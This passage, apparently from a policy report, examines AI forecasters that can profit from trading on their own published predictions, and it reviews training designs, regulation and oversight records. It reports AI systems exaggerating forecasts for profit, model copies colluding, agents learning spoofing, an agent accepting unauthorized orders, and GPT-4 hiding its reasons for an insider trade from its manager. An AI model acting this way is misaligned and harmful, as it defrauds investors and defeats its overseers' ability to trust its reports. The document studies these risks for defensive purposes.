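Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict the fixed profit almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed inaccurate because publishing them changed the profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 when the network published 6, and the forecast that would have come true was 10.5.

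This failure matters less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks usually want to prevent them. Health officials may find a forecast of 100,000 cases if nobody responds more useful than a forecast of 40,000 after everyone does. But an investor who wants to know next month's share price would be misled by a forecast that leaves out how people respond to it.

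*Counterfactual Planning* also describes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. The company could then publish every forecast, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model described a world without them.

Real erasures provide little data. If a system answers 500 questions a day and hides 1% of its answers, it learns from only five a day. Erasures also fail if someone responds to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. This problem could be permanent in markets, since rival companies may publish similar forecasts from similar models.

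If the system trades, the erasure has to cancel any orders based on the forecast as well as hide the forecast, because those orders would move the price even if no one read it. The developer also has to leave profits from published forecasts out of the oracle's reward, or the oracle will again have an incentive to influence readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. They acknowledge that this works badly when giving an answer can make it true. An oracle that is only allowed to name one share from a list can still make that share rise by naming it.

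### Forecasting the result of each action

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action people might take. In an epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, a large outbreak will happen unless officials impose social distancing, which they do only if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it, so no single forecast is correct. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be a large outbreak without distancing and none with it. Officials then choose distancing, and both statements remain true.

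This is guaranteed to work only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the named action. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the number of cases that would occur without distancing depends on what the forecaster publishes. The forecaster would then have to condition on people's voluntary precautions as well.

Nobody can check a conditional forecast about an action that the client did not take, as in the earlier example of the investor with two projects. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when a client always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast and the best choice.

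The consequences could be much worse in an epidemic. Suppose the chance of a large outbreak is 30% with distancing and 90% without it. A forecaster that reports these chances honestly leads officials to choose distancing, and its average squared error is 0.21. If it instead reports 95% with distancing and 90% without, officials do nothing, and its average squared error falls to 0.09.

Boeken and colleagues describe three ways to score such forecasts properly:

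- **Pay for the client's benefit.** The forecaster earns more when the outcome is good for the client, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to justify causing a worse decision. If avoiding an outbreak is worth 1 point, distancing is worth 0.6 points more than doing nothing, so the bonus has to stay below 0.6. The client must know the value of each outcome and a minimum difference between the actions.
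- **Remove the loss from uncertainty.** The client estimates how unpredictable the event was and charges the forecaster only for the rest of its error. This also works for some forecasts without conditions, but it takes at least two comparable outcomes for each action. An epidemic or an election happens only once.
- **Choose actions partly at random.** The client gives every action some chance and multiplies the score by the inverse of that chance. If officials chose to do nothing 5% of the time, they would multiply the score in those cases by 20. They would also have to risk an outbreak just to test a forecast.

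None of these measures removes a position the forecaster already holds. Suppose it owns airline shares, which would fall if officials imposed distancing. It can protect them by claiming that distancing would not work, and if officials believe the claim, nobody tests it. Paying the forecaster for benefits to the public helps only if the payment exceeds what it would lose on the shares.

Conditional forecasts of share prices are also difficult to make, because the forecast affects the price through the orders of thousands of investors and of the system itself. A forecast such as "$110 if investors buy a million more shares" may be correct, but readers still have to guess how many shares investors will buy.

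### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson proposes scoring at least two forecasters against each other to solve the problem of untested forecasts. Each forecaster's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. If a forecaster steers the client toward a more predictable outcome, all the accuracy scores improve equally and its reward doesn't change.

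The client takes the action that looks best when each action is judged by its most favorable forecast. Suppose both forecasters in the epidemic example falsely report a 95% chance of an outbreak with distancing. If one of them switched to the true figure of 30%, officials would choose distancing, and the honest forecaster's average squared error would be 0.21, against about 0.63 for its rival. Each forecaster therefore has a reason to correct the other's false report.

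Hudson proved that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report (an equilibrium), the client takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it, though forecasts for other actions may be inaccurate. Hudson also proved that any rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum if it treats all forecasters alike, all actions alike and all outcomes alike, so a developer is unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

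To choose among many actions, the client can divide them into two groups, ask for forecasts about both, discard the worse group, and repeat until one action remains. Ten comparisons are enough for about 1,000 actions.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately gave forecasters credit for influencing the client's choice. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions the client took, but its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The client's results stopped improving at about the same time as that fall. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the client's results continued to improve.

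In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the client. The best treatment was to have one model produce two slightly different forecasts and to score those forecasts against each other. This reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the reward for influence. Both experiments used a small artificial world, so they are weak evidence about large language models in real markets.

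The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. It also assumes that they care only about their scores, which is a serious limitation for a system that trades. To see why, suppose two forecasters predict a share price in the linear example and a website publishes their average. Each earns its rival's squared error minus its own. Without positions, each does best by being honest if the influence is below 1. If each also owns x shares, its best exaggeration is

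xa / (4(1 − a))

With an influence of 0.5 and 100 shares each, both forecasters exaggerate by $25, which raises the price by $12.50. Each gains $1,250 on its shares, and neither is penalized because their accuracy scores cancel out.

Collusion makes this worse, because if the two forecasters agree to exaggerate by the same amount, their scores stay at zero however much they exaggerate, while their profits grow with the exaggeration. Two copies of one model, owned by one company with one trading account, might be able to do this without communicating.

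### Choosing the forecast outside the model

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proposes training a forecaster that has no stake in the effects of its predictions. It would learn only from a fixed dataset. Developers could not use what happened after they released a forecast to reward the model or to choose between versions of it. They could add later outcomes to the dataset for a new model, but only as ordinary observations.

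The forecaster could still predict its own influence. Its developers would use it to estimate how likely the event would be if they published each possible number, and a separate program would search for a number that matches the resulting probability. In the bank-run example, the program would find 10%, 60% and 90%. People could write and inspect the rule for choosing among them, such as a preference for the safest outcome. If no number matches, the program would pick the one with the smallest error. For the pupil in the tutoring example, that would be 50%, which misses the resulting probability by 10 points.

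This proposal addresses the main weakness of retraining, which leaves the choice of fixed point to chance. It also includes a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster:

probability of a dangerous forecaster ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous forecasters among all those with a similar training loss, and C is the maximum factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of training a dangerous forecaster would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure them for a real model.

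The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors. Exaggerating the forecast for a single share may require only one error, so the bound has little bearing on ordinary market manipulation. Bengio and colleagues also leave the safety of larger systems built around the forecaster to other work.

If the system also trades, the rule for choosing which forecast to publish has to exclude profit, even if the forecaster itself has no stake. An honest forecaster could tell a trading program that publishing a forecast of $120 would raise a share's price from $100 to $110. If the program chose which forecast to publish according to profit, it would have the information it needed to manipulate the price.

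### Training the forecaster and the trader separately

Training separate models is a sensible starting point for a company that wants to both forecast and trade. It could train one model to forecast accurately, with outcomes held fixed, and another to trade on the forecasts for profit. The trader could read the forecasts but not change them. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works, and the trader's incentives could still influence the forecasts in several ways.

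If one model writes both the forecast and the order, rewarding it for profit makes every part of a profitable answer more likely, including an exaggerated forecast. Even if the developer rewards the forecast only for accuracy and the order only for profit, learning to trade could still change the forecasts, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both. It would be safer to use separate models and freeze the forecaster's weights before training the trader.

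A developer who has to share weights could test for this leak by having the model answer the same unpublished questions before and after it learns to trade. If the evidence stays the same but the model's forecasts rise mainly for assets the system owns, the reward for profit has probably affected the forecasts.

A shared reward is dangerous even if the models have separate weights. If the forecaster receives part of the company's trading profit, it effectively holds a position. Hiding the company's trades from the forecaster would help little, because the trader normally buys when the forecast is above the market price and sells when it is below, so the forecaster can infer the direction of the trade.

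The company can also create a shared reward by accident. Suppose it trains ten forecasters on accuracy alone, then keeps the one whose forecasts earn its trader the most money. This choice favors any forecaster that exaggerates in a way that moves prices. The company should instead compare the forecasters on accuracy, using unpublished forecasts that it does not trade on.

The trader and the forecaster need different feedback. If the trader trains on recorded prices, which its orders cannot move, it will learn that large orders cost no more per share than small ones, and it will trade too much. If it trains on profit from live trading, it can learn to make money by moving prices.

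One possible compromise is to charge the trader for its price impact but exclude from its reward any gains caused by the system's own influence. Suppose a share starts at $100, the trader buys 1,000 at an average of $100.50, and the price later reaches $103. If randomized tests suggest that the system's orders and published forecast caused $2 of the rise, the company could value the shares at $101 for training. The trader's reward would then be $500 instead of $2,500. This requires a good estimate of the system's influence, because a $1 error would change the reward by $1,000.

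## Who should oversee a system that publishes and trades?

Securities analysts, credit raters and the banks that supply data for financial benchmarks can also profit by shaping what they publish. Regulators restrict all three groups, and many of their rules could apply to an AI system with small changes. It is harder to prove that an AI system manipulated a market, or to obtain the records that would show it.

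### Rules for people with the same conflict

During the technology boom of the late 1990s, analysts at large US investment banks recommended shares in companies whose business the banks wanted. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from investment banking.

Other US rules deal directly with trading. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, bars a firm from changing its own holdings of a security based on advance knowledge of its research reports. The firm must also limit what its traders can learn from its researchers. Analysts must disclose their holdings in the companies they cover, and firms must set periods when analysts may not trade those shares. These rules apply to brokerage firms that publish research on securities, so they don't cover an AI company that isn't a broker or that publishes odds on an election.

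In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled on a smaller publisher, an investment adviser that bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers and sold them after the price rose. The Court held that the regulator could require the adviser to disclose this practice without proving that the adviser meant to harm anyone. But in 1985 the Court held that the law behind that ruling exempts genuine publishers of impersonal advice, and a public forecasting website might qualify.

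The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation describes this problem almost exactly. Under the regulation, a person commits manipulation if they take a position in a financial instrument, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on the price, unless they properly disclose the conflict of interest at the same time. A system that bought a share at $100, published a forecast of $120 and sold at $110 would break this rule if it kept its position secret. If it disclosed the position, the EU's general ban on giving misleading signals could still apply.

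A US rule prohibits a credit rating agency from rating a company if the agency, or an analyst who worked on the rating, directly owns the company's securities. EU rules also bar analysts from trading the securities of companies they rate. A downgrade can raise a company's borrowing costs and so make default more likely. The same reasoning would support barring an AI system from holding a company's bonds if lenders relied on the system's forecasts of default.

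After the LIBOR scandal, the EU required benchmark administrators to use data from actual transactions where available and suitable, and required banks that contribute data to manage their conflicts of interest and keep records. Since January 2026, these rules have mainly covered widely used benchmarks. The United States has no equivalent general law, but a rate based on actual overnight loans has replaced dollar LIBOR. An AI forecast would become a benchmark if contracts paid out based on it, and its owner should then not be allowed to hold those contracts.

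Evidence on whether such rules work is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the reforms of the early 2000s. Afterward, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. They were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative. The technology boom ended at about the same time, so the rules may not explain all of these changes.

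Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase, and their estimates rose by about $1.

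### Separation when one model does both jobs

A bank separates research from trading by keeping people apart. This works because a trader who hasn't seen a report usually cannot guess what is in it. But a trading copy of an AI model could learn roughly what the forecasting copy will predict, before the forecast is published, by answering the same question with the same public information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which leading models repeated 50–96% of their decisions when given identical inputs, so the trading copy's guess would often be right even if the two copies never communicated.

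Separate weights and rewards reduce the influence of trading on the forecasts, but they do not stop this kind of trading ahead. Banks also keep restricted lists of securities that staff may not trade while a sensitive project is under way. An AI company could similarly block its trading program from any market that its forecaster will soon discuss in public.

Something outside the model has to block unauthorized trades. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent that could place orders directly accepted all 36 unauthorized actions that the researchers tried to get it to take. An agent with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. When a separate program checked each order against the agent's permissions, it blocked all 36 and approved all eight legitimate orders.

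A company's restricted list cannot cover trades by other companies. A hedge fund that licenses the same model as a forecasting website could ask the model the same question and trade before the website publishes its forecast. This may be ordinary research, since the website has told the fund nothing. But it would let the fund profit from the website's influence, and neither company's internal rules would prevent it.

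### Manipulation without a manipulator

US manipulation law often depends on what a person intended. The federal definition of spoofing, for example, is bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", as quoted in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). Suppose a company tells an agent only to maximize profit, and the agent learns through trial and error to place and cancel orders. No employee planned the strategy or discussed it in an email, so investigators have little of the evidence they normally use to prove intent.

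Cline (2026), a lawyer at an AI company, calls this the "intent gap" in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and prediction markets. Cline argues that three ways of holding the company responsible would fail:

- **Willful blindness** applies to people who strongly suspect wrongdoing and avoid confirming it. An engineer who chose profit as the goal may never have suspected that the agent would manipulate prices.
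- **An employer's liability for its staff** does not clearly extend to software, which has no employment relationship.
- **Liability for controlling someone who breaks the law** requires that the controller knowingly induced the violation or did not act in good faith. It also requires a violation, which may not exist if nobody had the necessary intent.

The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. A company that saw its agent manipulate prices in testing and released it anyway would struggle to show good faith. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule also covers reckless conduct. In the EU, criminal penalties require proof of intent, but regulators can impose civil penalties without it for trades that give misleading signals.

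Cline proposes looking for fault in people's earlier decisions about the agent's goal, training and release. This approach suits a system that publishes and trades. In experiments like Byrd's, an agent's profit rose when it could post opinions, so a developer who rewards profit and lets the agent publish cannot easily claim that manipulation was unforeseeable. But failing to foresee harm is closer to negligence than to intent, and a court might refuse to extend existing law to cover it.

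Cline would also give companies a presumption of innocence if they document their design choices, test for manipulation and keep records of training. The presumption could protect a company with good paperwork whose agent manipulated the market anyway. It would be safer if the presumption depended on test results, such as whether the system's forecasts change when it holds a position.

It can also be hard to prove that a forecast was false. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the LIBOR convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders. They had sought submissions that suited the bank's positions, but prosecutors had not proved that the submitted rates were false. A forecaster with influence can create the same problem. In the earlier bank-run example, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true. A system that had bet against the bank could publish 90% and cause the run, and its forecast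 would still be correct. A law against false statements would not cover this, so an overseer would need a rule about how the system chooses among correct forecasts.

### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets grew faster than the rules for them. US exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, up from an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020, according to CFTC figures that Cline cites. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CFTC asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading.

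The CFTC is most concerned about outcomes that one person or a small group controls, such as a referee's decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). It has also warned exchanges about bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). Kalshi now verifies the employment of people who trade in sensitive markets (The Block, *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*).

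These measures target insiders and people who can decide the outcome, and a widely read forecaster is neither. The CFTC's staff consider a contract safer if its outcome is broad enough that no single actor could easily manipulate it. A national election passes this test, but a popular forecast could still move the contract's price, and many agents acting on one forecast could move the price further.

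On November 23 the CFTC announced a final rule on reporting data about event contracts that traders have fully paid for in advance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The proposal had set a default reporting level of 25 contracts, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*. If each contract pays $1, this position is worth at most $25, so the threshold would reveal almost any trader large enough to matter. On December 4 the agency approved another rule, on contracts about activities that the law singles out, such as war and gaming (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)). That rule covers only certain subjects, but a forecaster with a position can pose a danger on any subject.

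For shares, US oversight of AI agents is less developed. In December 2025, FINRA warned about agents that act beyond their users' authority and said it expects firms to test and monitor them. Federal guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, which took effect in April 2026, does not cover AI agents. Wang and Saxena report that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 13 questions about agents that make similar trades.

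The Bank of England has come closest to describing the incentive to cause an event one has bet on. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks (Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*). It added that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely (quoted in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*). A year later, the Bank told Parliament that it was running simulations and working with other countries to understand trading agents. This testing will focus on herding during sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A test for herding could miss a single system that profits from how readers react to what it publishes.

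The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said in February 2026 that an investment firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others. A firm that rents a model is therefore responsible for the agent's orders, but the statement does not settle who is responsible for a forecast's influence if the model's developer publishes the forecast and another firm trades.

### What an overseer needs to see

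An overseer needs the forecasts and the trades on one timeline. The following invented record concerns an event contract that pays $1:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | System stores an internal forecast of 52%; price is 50 cents; no position |
| 9:05 | System buys 20,000 YES contracts at 50 cents |
| 9:30 | System publishes a forecast of 60% |
| 9:45 | Price reaches 54 cents |
| 10:00 | System sells all its contracts at 54 cents |

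The system gained $800. The exchange would see only a good trade, and readers would see only a 60% forecast for an event that might well happen. With all the records, the overseer could see that the system published a number 8 points above its own estimate and sold as the market responded. If randomized tests had shown that publishing a forecast 10 points above the price usually raises the price by 4 points, the overseer could attribute the whole gain to publication.

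If a system does not store a separate internal forecast, the overseer could ask the same model the same question again, with the same information but no mention of the system's trading position. If the forecast usually falls when the position is left out, the position was influencing it. This test takes many runs because leading models do not always give the same answer to the same question. It also requires the exact version of the model that made the original forecast, and the supplier may have changed the model since then without telling the firm.

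Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that would help a reviewer understand a trading agent, including time-stamped inputs, the model version, the agent's memory, the reason for each order, human approvals and outside records such as a broker's statement. In the studies they reviewed, the record kept most often was the agent's stated reasoning, which is among the weakest evidence. In one of those studies, researchers gave GPT-4 a trading job, put it under pressure and passed it inside information. It usually traded on the information and then left the real reason for the trade out of its report to its manager.

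None of these studies recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Ren and colleagues require five things: the inputs, the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and any human intervention. The most complete studies recorded three. Because the list covers only trading, an overseer of a system that publishes would also need a record of each forecast, when readers could first see it, roughly how many did, and the forecasts the company withheld for testing.

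Records are useful only if nobody can change them without detection. US brokers must either keep electronic records in a form that they cannot overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them restore altered records. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Neither law settles whether an agent's instructions and memory count as records.

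The largest gap concerns coordination across firms. Ren and colleagues found no study that records it in a live market. If 50 firms' agents buy the same contract within a minute, the agents may have colluded, used the same model or read the same public forecast. Each firm's own records could look normal, so distinguishing these explanations would require combining trades from all the firms with the time of the forecast and the models each firm used. Ren and colleagues suggest starting with public trading contests, where outsiders can verify the trades.

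No single company can oversee a system that publishes forecasts and trades on them, because an exchange sees only the orders on its own market and a publisher sees only its own forecasts. The exchange is the natural first overseer of event contracts, since it must already keep audit trails and watch for prohibited trading (A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* (2026)). But it earns money from trading, so a regulator should be able to demand the publisher's records and match them to the orders. In the United States, the SEC oversees shares and the CFTC oversees event contracts. If a system published election odds and traded shares that respond to them, each agency could have only half of the evidence unless both identified the system in the same way and shared data.

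### A ban, a delay or a limit

Banning a company from publishing forecasts about anything it trades would remove the conflict of interest without requiring anyone to measure influence or prove intent. The rules for credit raters show that such a ban can work, at least for a few licensed firms whose customers pay for ratings.

If forecasters were banned from both publishing and trading, the public would lose some information. Chen and colleagues point to an old result in economics that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it. Some researchers cover that cost by trading. In 2011 the short seller Muddy Waters accused the timber company Sino-Forest of fraud while betting against it. The company sought bankruptcy protection the next year, and Canadian regulators later found that it had defrauded investors. Under a ban, Muddy Waters would have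 had to choose between publishing its findings and trading on them, and might not have investigated at all.

A company that chose to trade would still convey some of its information by moving the price toward its estimate, but readers could not see or check its reasoning.

A delay would let the system both publish and trade, but at different times. It could do little harm to society when a forecaster only learns early what everyone will soon know. Chen and colleagues note that trading on such news earns a private profit but has little social value, unlike discovering something that would otherwise stay hidden.

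A system can exploit a delay that applies only after publication. Suppose an exaggerated forecast raises a share's price from $100 to $110, and the system has to wait a week before trading. If the price corrects as slowly as the markets on Manifold did, it will still be at $107.50. The system can then bet against the share and gain $7.50 as the price returns to $100. A ban on trading before publication, however, can deprive an honest forecaster of the profit from its discovery. If it discovers that a $100 share is worth $103 and has to publish first, its readers will take the profit.

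Event contracts allow a better version, in which the forecaster may trade first but must hold the contracts until the event is decided. In the invented record, the system made 4 cents per contract by selling to its readers. If it had been forced to hold, its expected profit would have been only 2 cents, a reward for knowledge equal to the difference between its real estimate of 52% and the price of 50 cents. The rule would tie up money for months, though, and would not help if the forecast could change the event itself. Shares have no settlement date, so regulators would have to choose an arbitrary holding period.

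Position limits tied to influence would aim at the source of the incentive. In the earlier model, where a forecaster weighs profit against a penalty for error, the position that keeps the exaggeration below D dollars is

x = 2λ(1 − a)²D / a

With λ = 1,000 and a maximum exaggeration of $1, the limits are:

| Influence a | Largest position |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9,633 shares |
| 0.5 | 1,000 shares |
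| 0.9 | 22 shares |

The more influential a forecaster is, the less it could trade, ranging from almost freely for one with few readers to hardly at all for a very influential one. Setting the limit requires a good estimate of influence. If the regulator estimates it at 0.5 and it is really 0.6, a forecaster at the limit will exaggerate by $1.88 instead of $1. Influence also differs between markets and changes as an audience grows, and a company can hide positions in affiliates. Regulators would have to use broad bands and leave a wide margin for error.

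### Disclosure and market design

Disclosure preserves the most information. Companies can keep publishing and trading, and readers can decide how much to trust them. AI readers may use disclosures better than the people in the coin experiment did, because a program can compare thousands of past forecasts with the positions behind them. For this to work, the company would have to publish its position in a standard format with each forecast and report any later change quickly, since a general warning that it "may hold positions" would be useless.

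But disclosure could increase a forecaster's influence. If readers learn that a successful system has just bought a contract, some will copy the purchase. The position then works as a second forecast, and the system can profit by disclosing it and then selling to the people who copy it.

Changes to the market would apply to every trader, whoever publishes the forecast. Chen and colleagues argue that exchanges should not list contracts that give traders a reason to cause the event. Exchanges could also pay for useful evidence instead of relying on traders to supply it. In a simulation by the same researchers, a program gathered evidence about whether companies had released datasets. When it was paid for each report instead of for new evidence, it kept reporting the same things, which raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The payment rule therefore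 needs to be designed as carefully as the reward used to train a forecaster.

Automatic halts can limit the damage when many agents follow one source, but existing halts may be too slow. In 300 simulated runs in which Wang and Saxena gave agents a fake headline, the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started. Halts and loss limits that worked without waiting for the language model prevented the crashes. However, these controls do little about a system that moves a price by 4 cents and then sells. Refusing to list a contract also removes whatever the public would have learned from its price.

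The right choice depends on how people use the forecasts. A ban makes sense for a system whose published numbers determine payments, since even a small distortion transfers money directly. For a company like FutureSearch, with about $100,000 in its trading account, a ban would sacrifice public forecasts to prevent a small risk. It would be more proportionate to require the company to disclose each position and hold event contracts to settlement, with stricter limits if tests showed that its forecasts had begun to move prices.
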